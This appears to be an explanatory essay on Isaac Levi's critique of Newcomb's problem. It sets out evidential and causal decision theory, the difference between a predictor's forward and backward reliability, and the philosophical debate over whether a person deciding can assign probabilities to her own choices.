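# Isaac Levi's "A Note on Newcombmania" and the claim that Newcomb's problem is ill-posed

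## Newcomb's problem and the dispute Levi entered

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally when outcomes are uncertain. Someone must choose between taking one box and taking two after a very reliable predictor has guessed her choice and filled the boxes accordingly. Philosophers have argued about the right choice since Robert Nozick published the puzzle in 1969. Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, first wrote about it in 1975 and returned to it in 1982 in "A Note on Newcombmania," a six-page paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*. He held that the usual version of the problem leaves out a probability needed to justify taking one box. Later he also argued, as the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had before him, that people should not assign probabilities to their own options while deciding what to do.

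The puzzle began with William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California. Nozick heard it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, David Kruskal of Princeton. He wrote about it in his dissertation and then in the 1969 article. These writings led to the "Newcombmania" of Levi's title, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick remarked that the answer is clear to almost everyone, though people disagree about what it is.

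### The boxes and the money

In Nozick's version, you face a being in whose predictions you have enormous confidence. It has often predicted your choices and, so far as you know, has never been wrong. In front of you are two boxes. One holds $1,000, which you can see. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before you choose, the being put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. It also left the box empty if it predicted that you would randomize your choice, for example by tossing a coin.

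| | Being predicted one-boxing | Being predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Each choice has a simple argument for it. If I take both boxes, the being has almost certainly foreseen it and I will get $1,000, whereas if I take only the opaque box, I will almost certainly get a million. So I should one-box. On the other hand, the million is either in the box already or it isn't, and taking both boxes gets me $1,000 more either way. So I should two-box. This second argument appeals to dominance, the principle of taking the option that does better in every state when the choice does not affect the state.

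William Lane Craig (1987) recounts in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* how Nozick added details to support each choice. Some favor taking only the opaque box. Everyone who did so in the past got the million, and all the "shrewdies" who trusted dominance and took both boxes got $1,000. A bystander could sensibly bet, at high odds, that you will get only $1,000 if you take both, and so could you. Another detail favors taking both. Suppose the opaque box has a glass side facing a friend, who can see whether the million is there. Whatever he sees, he hopes you will take both boxes, and you know this.

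### Two ways to value an option

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability. Her conditional credence P(X | Y) is how probable she takes X to be, supposing Y is true. It equals P(X and Y) divided by P(Y), so it is defined only when P(Y) is above zero.

Evidential decision theory values an option by its expected utility given the news that you choose it. Causal decision theory values an option by what choosing it would bring about. J. Dmitri Gallow, in a review of the essay collection *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, gives both rules as sums over a set of states S. Exactly one of the states obtains, and the choice A has no effect on which:

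Evidential value of A = Σ P(S | A) × utility of (A and S)

Causal value of A = Σ P(S) × utility of (A and S)

The two rules differ only in the probabilities they use. The evidential rule uses the probability of each state given the act, and the causal rule uses the state's unconditional probability.

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever choice is made, and let utility equal dollars. On the evidential rule:

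One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

Craig does the calculation with these numbers, but the predictor could be much less reliable. One-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. If the predictor is equally reliable about both choices, any reliability above 50.05% is enough. Gallow's example uses a predictor who is right 60% of the time. With Nozick's payoffs, that gives one-boxing an evidential value of $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000.

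To apply the causal rule, let p be your credence that the million is in the opaque box. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. So two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, and the predictor's reliability doesn't affect the comparison.

The 0.9 in the evidential sum is the probability of a prediction given a choice. Levi's note depends on the difference between this and the probability of a choice given a prediction.

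One early response to the clash was to disqualify the dominance argument. Craig cites James Cargile and Doris Olin, among others, for the view that dominance is valid only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts as well as causally independent of them. In Newcomb's problem they are not: your choice is strong evidence about the prediction. Nozick had an answer to this in his 1969 article. A man knows that his father was either S, who had a fatal hereditary disease, or T, who did not. If S was his father, he will die of the disease too. The disease also makes people intellectually inclined. The man is choosing between graduate school and a career in baseball, and slightly prefers the academic life. Nozick puts numbers on the outcomes:

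| | S is his father | T is his father |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate school | −20 | 100 |
| Baseball | −25 | 95 |

School is better by 5 in either column. But choosing school is evidence that S is his father, and if it raises his credence in that by more than about 0.04 (5 divided by the 120 points at stake), the evidential rule favours baseball. Nozick called this recommendation "perfectly wild", since playing baseball doesn't change who the man's father was. He concluded that what matters is whether your actions influence the state, not whether the state came about earlier. He allowed that if the being literally sees the future, you should take only the opaque box. Stephen Maitzen and Garnett Wilson (2003) point out in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* that Nozick did not think one-boxing in the original problem was as plainly wrong as choosing baseball.

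### The debate in 1981

By 1981 the two-boxers had a worked-out theory. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) proposed calculating an act's expected utility from the probabilities of counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if one performed a given act. They used a case much like Nozick's. King Solomon learns that charismatic kings rarely face revolts, that charisma is purely genetic, and that kings who commit adultery tend to lack it. He would welcome the news that he was about to abstain, because it would be evidence that he is charismatic. Gibbard and Harper thought it would still be irrational for him to abstain for that reason. They wanted an act's utility to measure its "genuine expected efficacy" in producing what the agent wants, rather than how welcome the news of the act would be. Newcomb's problem has the same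 structure, so they recommended taking both boxes.

David Lewis agreed with them. In *Causal decision theory* (1981), he argued that the usual noncausal theory is simpler but sometimes gives the wrong answer. In a four-page companion piece, *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), he traced the disagreement to two kinds of conditional. One-boxers use indicatives and reason that if they take one box they will be millionaires, and if they take both they will not. Two-boxers use counterfactuals and reason that, whatever they end up with after taking both boxes, they would have had $1,000 less if they had taken only one. One-boxers often ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so smart. Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a million to take, because the predictor had reserved it for people who choose irrationally.

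Lewis did not think this reply would persuade anyone on the other side, and he argued that it shouldn't. He imagined a predictor who announces that she will leave the million only for people whose choice she expects to be irrational by the evidential rule. If one-boxing is the irrational choice, then one-boxers can expect a million, which makes one-boxing rational by that rule. The same goes for two-boxing. If the choices tie, neither is irrational and she never leaves a million, but then two-boxing wins by $1,000 and there is no tie. So no such predictor is possible. A one-boxer can therefore consistently hold that a predictor could richly reward irrationality only by taking the chooser by surprise. Lewis called the result a standoff.

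In "Counterfactuals and Newcomb's Problem" (*Journal of Philosophy*, 1981), Terence Horgan defended one-boxing with counterfactuals, which two-boxers had used to argue for their own side. Suppose you are about to take only the opaque box, and the million is there. What would happen if you took both? On Lewis's approach, we look at the possible world most similar to ours in which you do take both. But similarity is vague, so we have to decide which respects count most. Lewis normally holds the past fixed, so the million stays in the box and you would get $1,001,000. Horgan held the predictor's accuracy fixed instead. In the closest world where you take both, the predictor therefore foresaw that and left the opaque box empty, and you would get $1,000. This way of reading a counterfactual is called "backtracking", because it runs from a different choice now to a different prediction earlier.

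The part of Horgan's argument that mattered for Levi was his reason for preferring the backtracking reading. Horgan said that the chooser is virtually certain that the being has predicted correctly, and that her certainty does not rest on any belief about which option she will take. She should therefore ignore worlds in which the being errs. In the remaining worlds, she either takes one box and gets $1 million or takes both and gets $1,000. Horgan thought that two-boxers had no comparable argument. They could only repeat that she would be $1,000 better off with both boxes whatever the opaque box holds, which is true only if one has already decided to hold the past fixed.

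Horgan did not extend the treatment to every case of this kind. In one such case, a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. Maitzen and Wilson quote him as endorsing quitting only if the gene also affects what smokers choose when deciding whether to quit.

Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that the argument was circular, because saying that the chooser's certainty holds however she chooses already assumes the backtracking reading of the counterfactuals. Horgan replied that he meant independence from her beliefs about what she will choose, which involves no counterfactuals. That seems a fair answer to Eells, but it does not force a two-boxer to accept that worlds with a mistaken predictor are irrelevant. Horgan himself by then called the debate a "hopeless stalemate", though Craig thinks he conceded too much. A later one-boxing paper, *Two-boxing is irrational*, argues from ordinary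 language. On Gibbard and Harper's reading, either "if I were to one-box the predictor would have predicted that I would" or the matching claim about two-boxing must be false, even if the predictor never errs, and the paper calls this doubtful as a claim about English. That may be right, but English seems to allow both readings, so it remains open which one should guide a choice.

### Levi's note and its place in his work

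Levi came to the dispute from the theory of probability and induction. He took his doctorate at Columbia and later held its John Dewey chair in philosophy, and his books before the note included *Gambling with Truth* (1967) and *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). He had also written on the puzzle before Horgan did, in *Newcomb's Many Problems*, which appeared in *Theory and Decision* in 1975 and was reprinted in 1978 in the same two-volume collection as Gibbard and Harper's paper. The note appeared in 1982, a year after Horgan's article and in the same journal.

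Levi wrote on the subject for more than two decades, according to the bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Isaac Levi*. In 1985 he published "Common Causes, Smoking and Lung Cancer" in the anthology that also included Horgan's reply to him. *The Covenant of Reason* came out in 1997, and in 2000 he reviewed James Joyce's book on causal decision theory. In 2007 he contributed *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* to a volume for the Swedish philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, who had challenged him on probabilities for one's own options.

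According to Craig, Levi accuses Horgan in the note of starting from a high probability that the agent will take both boxes if the being predicts she will, and wrongly inferring a high probability that the being will predict this if she takes both. Levi grants that she should take only the opaque box if the second probability is high, but he denies that the original problem entitles anyone to assume that it is. Craig adds that others have labelled Levi a "no-boxer" for this, and cites Richmond Campbell's introduction to the 1985 anthology.

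Craig does not attribute to the note any view on whether a chooser may have credences about her own choice. In 2007, Levi said his argument on that question was in two chapters of the 1997 book. He cited a 1977 paper by Spohn as advocating a similar thesis, and thanked Spohn and Teddy Seidenfeld for pushing him to it. By 2007 Levi was also using the thesis against Newcomb's problem, so a reader could easily assume that the note had already argued for it.

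## Levi's first claim: the story leaves out a needed probability

There are two ways to measure a predictor's reliability. Forward reliability, P(choice | prediction), is the probability that someone makes a choice given that the predictor predicted it. It is measured by the proportion of people expected to take one box who did so. Backward reliability, P(prediction | choice), is the probability that the predictor predicted a choice given that someone makes it. It is measured by the proportion of people who took one box whom the predictor had expected to do so. The two can differ greatly. For example, very few people who buy a lottery ticket win, even though nearly all winners bought one.

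According to Craig, Levi charged Horgan with inferring high backward reliability from high forward reliability. Levi described the problem the same way 25 years later, in 2007, when he wrote that the demon is a "good predictor" in the sense that the probability of a choice given its prediction is near one. To work out the probability of the prediction given the choice, you also need to know how probable each prediction was in the first place.

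In 1975 he seems to have started from a third figure, the share of all predictions that come true. The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, says that Levi read "highly accurate" this way in his first paper and argued that the solution was therefore indeterminate. Overall accuracy doesn't guarantee backward reliability either. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 players take one box, and the predictor predicts "two boxes" every time. It is right 99% of the time, but none of the one-boxers finds any money. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem* introduce the predictor only as "99% accurate", a description that also fits this predictor.

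### A hundred thousand plays

A predictor can be right in 90% of its one-box predictions and 90% of its two-box predictions, yet wrong about almost everyone who one-boxes. For example (the figures are not Levi's), it might make 100,000 predictions, of which only 10 are of one-boxing.

| | Players who take one box | Players who take both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor expected one-boxing | 9 (win $1,000,000) | 1 (wins $1,001,000) | 10 |
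| Predictor expected two-boxing | 9,999 (win $0) | 89,991 (win $1,000) | 99,990 |
| Total | 10,008 | 89,992 | 100,000 |
| Average winnings | about $899 | about $1,011 | |

Forward reliability is 90% in each row, and so is the predictor's overall accuracy. But only 9 of the 10,008 one-boxers (fewer than one in a thousand) find the million, as does one of the 89,992 two-boxers. Taking one box therefore raises the probability of the million by only about 0.0009. The evidential rule favors one box only if the rise exceeds 0.001, so here even that rule favors taking two.

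Suppose instead that the same predictor expects one-boxing half the time. Of the 50,000 people who take one box, 45,000 find the million, and they average $900,000. Of the 50,000 who take both, 5,000 find it, and they average $101,000. The evidential rule now favors taking one box, although forward reliability hasn't changed, so Levi was right that forward reliability alone can't settle which choice the rule favors.

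What changed is how often the predictor expects each choice. Let f be the forward reliability, the same for both predictions, and let q be the probability that the predictor expects one-boxing. Then Bayes' theorem gives:

P(expected one-boxing | takes one box) = fq / [fq + (1 − f)(1 − q)]

P(expected one-boxing | takes both) = (1 − f)q / [(1 − f)q + f(1 − q)]

The evidential rule favors one box when the first of these exceeds the second by more than 0.001. With f at 0.9, q has to pass about 11 in 100,000, so twelve predictions of one-boxing instead of ten would have reversed the advice in the table. The rule keeps favoring one box until predictions of *two*-boxing become just as rare. If f is only 0.6, the turning point is about 120 in 100,000. With f at 0.9 and $100,000 in the transparent box, it rises to about 1.2% of all predictions. The missing probability can therefore change the answer,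 but with Nozick's prizes it does so only if the predictions are extremely lopsided.

A predictor like the one in the table isn't very impressive, either. It was right 90,000 times, but someone who said "two boxes" every time would have been right 89,992 times. Its record is good largely because most of these people take both boxes.

Neal uses this in his reply to Levi. He requires that the predictor be right with the same probability R about people who take one box and people who take two, and says that this "focuses on the skill of the Predictor" regardless of how many people choose each way. Doctors similarly rate a diagnostic test by how often it detects a disease in people who have it and clears people who don't, because the chance that a positive result is correct depends partly on how common the disease is. Neal's requirement seems the more natural meaning of "a reliable predictor",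 though a reader can't know whether a storyteller had it in mind.

### What the storytellers say

In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) begins with the being's record of predicting your choices and those of other people in this very situation. The record leads you to believe that its prediction about you will "almost certainly" be correct, which is a claim about overall accuracy. Later versions are no more exact, so Levi's complaint is fair against them too. In the 1985 statement by Richmond Campbell that Maitzen and Wilson quote, the predictor is "almost 100 per cent reliable". In Arif Ahmed's 2018 statement, which thiagovscoelho (2025) quotes in *Against Newcomb*, it has "an excellent track record".

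Nozick's argument for one box, though, uses backward reliability. He restated the problem in a 1974 reply to readers of *Scientific American*, which Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. He wrote that if you take both boxes, the being "almost certainly will have predicted this", and likewise if you take one.

Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box, 37 would take both, and the other 22 suggested ways of cheating or thought the conditions impossible or contradictory. Nozick doesn't list anyone who complained of a missing probability. Many of the one-boxers multiplied the prizes by a single "probability that the Being was correct" and concluded that any value from .5005 up justified taking one box. Using one number for both choices assumes that the being is equally good at predicting each, which Levi said nobody had told them.

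Some writers do state the backward reliability that Levi found missing from the usual story. Three years before Levi's note, Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, defined the predictor's reliability as the average of two credences, that it predicts correctly given that the agent takes the thousand and given that he doesn't. If r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, the evidential rule recommends leaving the thousand behind only when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, or .5005. In the lopsided table above, the average is about .5004, so Lewis's test gives the right verdict. He was willing to call a case below the threshold a version of Newcomb's problem, but a "non-problem", since one should take the thousand on any conception of rationality. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) also states the predictor's accuracy as the probability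 that it predicted one box given that you took one.

### Horgan's stipulation

In his 1985 reply, which Craig summarizes, Horgan agreed that the usual story states only that most of the being's one-box predictions and most of its two-box predictions have been correct. He also agreed that this doesn't make the converse probabilities high. But he had always taken the story to include the further facts that almost everyone who took both boxes got $1,000, that almost everyone who took only the opaque box got $1,000,000, and that the agent knows this. He thought this reading natural because the paradox arises only if these things are true. He then allowed that there might be no fact of the matter about whether the story had included them, so he wrote, "I hereby stipulate that the conditions are included".

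Craig thinks Horgan conceded too much, because Nozick himself had put these conditions in the story. Craig cites three details from Nozick's 1969 article, some of which support his view more than others.

Nozick says that, as far as you know, the being has never been wrong about your own past choices. A record with no mistakes at all would supply the probability Levi says is missing, because both reliabilities would be 100%. But Nozick says only that the being has "often" been right about other people facing the boxes.

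The bystander's bet that you will get only $1,000 if you take both boxes would be very safe in the lopsided table, where 89,991 of the 89,992 two-boxers got exactly $1,000. Yet taking one box was still the worse choice by the evidential rule. Knowing that two-boxers do badly isn't enough to justify taking one box if one-boxers do just as badly.

The record of earlier players, in which every one-boxer got the million and the "shrewdies" got $1,000, gives high backward reliability for both choices, at least if enough people have tried each. But Nozick adds this record only after the basic story. So Craig seems right about Nozick's article as a whole, while Levi's complaint fits the opening description, which the versions by Campbell and Ahmed closely resemble.

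Craig also offers a way around Levi that doesn't depend on these details. He takes it from John Ferejohn, who drew up the payoffs according to whether the being is right or wrong:

| | Being predicts correctly | Being predicts incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither choice dominates here, so the agent has to maximize expected utility. If she is confident in the being, she should take one box. Craig says this escapes Levi's objection because the table doesn't mention what the being predicts.

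This table doesn't avoid the problem. If you give the first column a probability of 0.9, one-boxing comes out at $900,000, but in the lopsided example one-boxers average $899 even though the being is right 90% of the time. The calculation needs the probability that the being is right given that you take one box, which is backward reliability again. Nozick was more careful when he discussed the same table in 1974. He added "let us assume" when he said that the being's correctness is independent of what you do.

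Horgan faces a similar difficulty in a later essay, which thiagovscoelho quotes. There he assumes that the chooser knows it is extremely probable that she will act as predicted, and that her knowledge doesn't depend on any evidence about which act she will choose. Someone who had seen only the overall success rate in the lopsided example could know that she had a 90% chance of acting as predicted, without any clue to her own choice. It would not follow that the being is 90% likely to be right if she takes one box, so Horgan still needs his stipulation.

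### Campbell's objection

Campbell, who co-edited the volume containing Horgan's reply, objected that a stipulation like this spoils the problem. As Craig presents the argument, the original story is too indeterminate to support either decision rule. If you add enough to make it determinate, you impose so much structure that the story no longer gives intuitive support to the rule you favor, and you are just relying on the rule itself. Craig answers that Horgan doesn't win the argument just by making this stipulation, because he still has to argue for his backtracking counterfactuals.

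Craig's answer is good, and he could have gone further. If someone learns that 90% of one-boxers and 10% of two-boxers find the million, she has the conditional probabilities that the evidential rule uses, but she still has to decide which rule to follow. The causal rule uses her unconditional credence that the million is there, so a two-boxer can accept the same figures and still take both boxes. Nozick's case of graduate school and baseball is similar. He says what the choice is evidence of, and it still seems absurd to play baseball for that reason. A version of the problem can test the two rules against each other only if its figures lead them to recommend different choices.

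Campbell does have a point about intuitions that people formed from the looser story. The 89 readers who chose one box may have filled the gap with their own assumptions, and we can't tell from the vote count whether they all assumed the same thing.

### What is left of the claim

Two-boxers can accept everything Levi says about the probabilities, because on the causal rule two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the probability that the million is there. In each row of the table, the people who took both boxes got $1,000 more than those who took one. Two-boxers don't base their choice on the average winnings of each group. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to *Scientific American*, complained that one-boxers calculate those averages instead of comparing what a given individual would get from each choice. Lewis would also take both boxes, however good the predictor was.

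The missing probability leaves Levi without an answer because of how he values options. In 2007 he endorsed theories that use the probabilities of consequences given the option, and on such a theory the answer depends on backward reliability. So he could grant that high backward reliability would justify one-boxing and still refuse to recommend either choice in the original story. A causal theorist can agree that the story is underspecified and take both boxes anyway. But if backward reliability is too low, she can't use the story as an example in which her theory and its rival disagree.

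Ellery Eells argued in 1984 that neither Levi's 1975 analysis nor Horgan's solved Newcomb's problem. He defended an expanded and modified version of an analysis by Henry Kyburg, whose 1980 article "Acts and Conditional Probabilities" cites Levi. Levi could agree that he hadn't solved the original problem, since he thought it did not contain enough information for a solution.

Levi's first claim is a sound criticism of an inference and of the many versions of the story that give only a track record. But it doesn't show that anything is wrong with Newcomb's problem once someone states the backward reliability, which they can do in one sentence.

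One might also try to fill the gap without a stipulation, since a forward reliability f of 90% already makes one-boxing better by the evidential rule unless the chooser is almost certain what the being predicted. But she then needs a credence q that it predicted one-boxing, and q and f together determine how likely she is to take one box: fq + (1 − f)(1 − q). If q is 50%, she must give herself a 50% chance of one-boxing. In the lopsided case, she must give herself about 10%. By 2007 Levi objected to this step, because he thought that someone who is still deciding should have no credence about what she will choose.

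## Levi's second claim: a person choosing should not predict her own choice

Filling the gap in this way commits the chooser to predicting her own choice. Levi therefore concluded in 2007 that cases like Newcomb's problem "are not proper decision problems" and can't show that causal decision theory conflicts with its rivals.

Knowing both reliabilities would not get her out of this. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, points out that if she has conditional probabilities in both directions, she can solve for the unconditional ones. Let a be her credence that she will take one box, and q her credence that the predictor expected it. If both reliabilities are 90%:

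a = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)

q = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a)

The only solution is 0.5 for both. So a chooser who accepts Horgan's stipulation and the forward reliability, each at 90%, must think she is equally likely to take one box or two.

The person choosing avoids predicting her own choice if she knows only the backward reliability, which is all the evidential rule needs. Rabinowicz makes this point in defense of evidential theory, and Levi agreed that the theories he endorsed, which use conditional probabilities, need no probability for the option itself. His second claim therefore doesn't affect a version of the problem that gives the backward reliability but not the forward one.

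Levi thought this claim called both Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory and causal decision theory into question wherever they conflict. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the standard statement of evidential decision theory, Jeffrey gave every proposition a probability, including propositions about what the agent is about to do. If we define P(million | one-boxing) as a ratio, we have to divide by the probability of one-boxing. Rabinowicz suggests a more cautious evidential theory, in which the chooser can have a credence that she will get the million given that she one-boxes, without having a credence that she will one-box.

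Causal theory has a related difficulty. Its rule uses p, the chooser's credence that the million is in the box. If 90% of one-boxers and 10% of two-boxers find the million, then p = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), where a is her credence that she will one-box, so any value for p gives her a value for a. In Newcomb's problem she doesn't need p, because two-boxing dominates. Some causal theorists disclaim any use of credences about the chooser's own acts. Levi challenged them to explain how their advice ever differs from that of Leonard Savage's older expected utility theory. If it never does, he asked, "why all the fuss?" They can cite Newcomb's problem, where someone who knows the backward reliability but has no credence about her own choice should one-box by the conditional rule Levi accepted and two-box by dominance.

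### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

Levi's slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" covers two claims. His weak thesis is that a person choosing among several options should regard each as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing she fully believes rules it out. His strong thesis is that she should not assign credences to the options at all. She can still be certain that she will choose exactly one.

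Rabinowicz had stated the weak thesis as a ban on credences of 0 and 1. Levi thought this went too far, because something with probability 0 can still be possible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads will settle at one half with probability 1, but it is still possible that it won't.

Both theses apply only to the choice she is making now. Levi let her predict what she will choose next week, or what somebody else will choose. But the strong thesis also rules out credences about anything she takes to be correlated with her present options. In Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), a man is deciding between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence that he will go to Iraq, he can't have one that she will worry. Similarly, a chooser who knows the predictor's backward reliability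 can't have a credence that the million is in the box.

### Betting on one's own choice

Levi's main argument for the strong thesis starts from bets. Suppose option a is worth 10 to someone and option b is worth 6. While she is deciding, a bookmaker offers her a bet that pays 5 if she chooses a. (The figures are only for illustration.) She now has four options:

| | Takes the bet at price P | Refuses the bet |
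|---|---|---|
| Chooses a | 15 − P | 10 |
| Chooses b | 6 − P | 6 |

At any price below 5, she does best by taking the bet and choosing a. At a price of 5, she gets 10 with or without the bet, so she loses nothing by taking it. She will therefore pay up to the full stake. Her betting rate for a, which is the highest price she will pay divided by the stake, is therefore 1.

If her betting rate is also her credence, she is certain that she will choose a. By the weak thesis, b is then no longer one of her options. The same thing happens whenever one option is better than another. If two options tie for best and a third is worse, she will pay the full stake for a bet that she picks one of the best two, and the third is no longer an option. Rules of rational choice would then never exclude an available option. Levi thought that they sometimes must, so he gave up act credences instead.

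Spohn had argued in 1977 that bets on one's own acts don't reveal a credence. Rabinowicz illustrates this with an agent who prefers B to A by 4 units. If a bet on A costs 10 and pays 15, the net gain of 5 outweighs her preference for B, so she takes the bet and does A. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, the odds are the same but the gain is only 2, so she refuses. The odds would decide whether a small bet on an ordinary event, such as rain, was worth taking, but only the gain matters in a bet on her own act, so she has no betting rate for A.

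Spohn also had a simpler argument that doesn't involve bets. An act's value depends on the results the agent expects from it and how much she would like them. She picks the act she likes most, "be its probability as it may." An observer couldn't work out her credences about her own acts from her choices or preferences. Hájek, who quotes the passage, considers this one of the most interesting arguments for the thesis.

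In 2007 Levi said that neither he nor Spohn thought act credences incoherent in themselves. The incoherence arises only if one assumes both that credences fix betting rates and that rules of choice sometimes have an option to exclude. He admitted that he had not stated the first assumption in his 1997 book. Without such assumptions, he objects only that act credences are "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, meaning that the agent may have them but they don't help her decide.

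### Rabinowicz's reply, and Levi's answer

Rabinowicz objects that Levi's agent is willing to take the bet *and* choose option a, but that this doesn't show she is willing to take the bet on its own. He compares her to a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle. The driver is happy to swerve into another lane and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will swerve, he shouldn't accelerate. Likewise, someone who isn't sure she will choose option a shouldn't pay the full stake for a bet on it.

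Levi answered that such doubts do not arise. If she controls both the bet and the choice, "take the bet and choose a" is a single option, and she can be sure of carrying it out. If she is deciding only whether to bet, she isn't choosing between a and b at that moment, and Levi had never objected to her predicting her choice then.

Rabinowicz had anticipated much of this. He conceded that a deliberating agent has no ordinary betting rate for her options, because the offer of a bet changes her reasons for acting. But he concluded that we should stop equating credences with betting rates. Hájek gives a good example of why. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about it and his confidence would drop. He had a credence before the offer, but his willingness to bet wouldn't measure it.

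Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could in principle reveal act credences. The agent agrees to a price for a bet on her own act without knowing whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. Suppose she is 70% confident that she will choose a, and the bet pays 100 if she does. At a price of 60 she expects to lose 10 if she sells, and at 80 she expects to lose 10 if she buys. If she judges the deal by the worse of the two cases, she accepts only a price of 70. Because she has no idea whether she will buy or sell, the deal gives her no new reason to choose a or avoid it. Rabinowicz admits that this would hardly ever work in practice, since the slightest hint about which it will be would influence her choice.

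This shows that act credences needn't be incoherent, as Levi accepted in 2007, but not that they are useful. Rabinowicz gave further replies about their usefulness. First, an agent who had good evidence about her choice before deliberating needs a reason to discard it, and uselessness isn't a reason if the credence does no harm. Second, if an option looks unattractive and she is unlikely to choose it, she can save time by not thinking about it much.

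His third reply uses a case called Death in Damascus. Death, who is very good at predicting where people will be, tells someone that he is coming for her tomorrow. As she inclines towards staying in Damascus, she becomes more confident that Death will be there, which makes fleeing to Aleppo look better, and the reverse happens as she inclines towards Aleppo. Her changing credences about what she will do explain why she can't settle.

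Levi's 2007 paper answers the objection about bets but doesn't discuss these uses. Levi counted a credence as useful only if it helps to determine the expected values of the options. A credence that only saves time doesn't meet that standard, though it is useful in the ordinary sense. Death in Damascus is a more serious problem for him, because there the agent's credence about what she will do affects how good each option looks.

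Some useful self-predictions are compatible with Levi's claim. Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction*, a reply to Hájek, describes someone who has kept only 30% of her exercise resolutions and is considering training for a marathon. The figure may help her decide how to train and whether to get support. But sticking to the training is a series of future choices, and Levi allowed predictions about those. Vavova compares this runner with one who has a 30% chance of getting a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker could offer the same odds on both, but the first runner would be making a mistake if she treated her own resolve as a lottery. Vavova concludes that deliberation changes the role of such predictions without making them irrational.

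### Hájek's objections

Hájek rejects all the main arguments for the thesis. His best objection to Levi is about timing. A person can be certain that she will choose rationally and still not know which option is rational, since that may be what she is trying to work out. Until she does, the worse options remain serious possibilities. Levi might say that an ideally rational agent sees the answer at once, but Hájek replies that her rationality then leaves her nothing to deliberate about. Levi's bettor already knows that she prefers a to b, so Levi's argument applies at most to the short time between forming a preference and acting on it.

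Hájek also says that a rational person needn't be certain of her own rationality. This objection is less damaging to Levi, because he derived her certainty from her bets rather than assuming it. But the derivation requires credences to equal betting rates, and Hájek notes that Levi had refused to equate them in 1988, when he was criticizing a different argument about bets.

The weak thesis has problems too. Hájek points out that he can be certain he will choose the red wine and still be able to choose the white. Levi says an option isn't available to a person who is certain she won't take it, but most people don't use "available" that way.

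Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a draft paper, makes a fuller case against this part of Levi's view. She distinguishes being certain of an outcome from thinking that it doesn't depend on one's decision. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a fatal illness, and nothing she does can change that chance. The outcome is uncertain, but she has nothing to decide. Now suppose a woman is considering adopting a child. A friend who knows her well is sure that she will, and she trusts the friend and becomes certain too. She still hasn't decided, because she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to see them. It would be absurd for her to treat the matter as closed and stop deliberating, since she expects to adopt only because she expects to decide to. This seems right, and if it is, the weak thesis is false in its ordinary sense. Levi could keep it as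 a definition of "option," but then his argument about bets no longer shows that the agent can't choose b.

Hájek's positive case against the strong thesis begins with a diner who, before dinner, gives himself a 50% chance of ordering red wine. At seven o'clock he starts to deliberate. According to Levi, the diner should now have no credence about what he will order, though he can have one again once he has decided. But he hasn't learned anything that would justify giving up his credence, and Bayesians normally think that credences should change only in response to evidence. While he deliberates, the diner can also judge that he is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than a shot of petrol.

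Liu and Price (2019) reply in *Heart of DARCness* that such gaps are common. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident at lunch that the butler did it, and then found new evidence. While she walks around the garden thinking it over, it would be misleading to say that she is still 75% confident, and she has no new figure yet. Unlike Marple, the diner has no new evidence to think about and has only started deciding. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference and explain the diner's case separately.

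The explanation comes from the philosopher Richard Moran. If you ask someone whether she believes it is raining, she normally answers by thinking about the weather, not by studying herself. Similarly, if you ask her what she is going to order, she thinks about what to order. Liu and Price imagine a guest whose landlady asks whether he will have toast today, and then whether he *expects* to order toast today. While he is still deciding, he answers the second question by going back to the first. This is a good description of how people usually answer such questions, but the guest can still notice that he has ordered toast every day this week and conclude that he will order it today.

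### How much of the dispute is verbal

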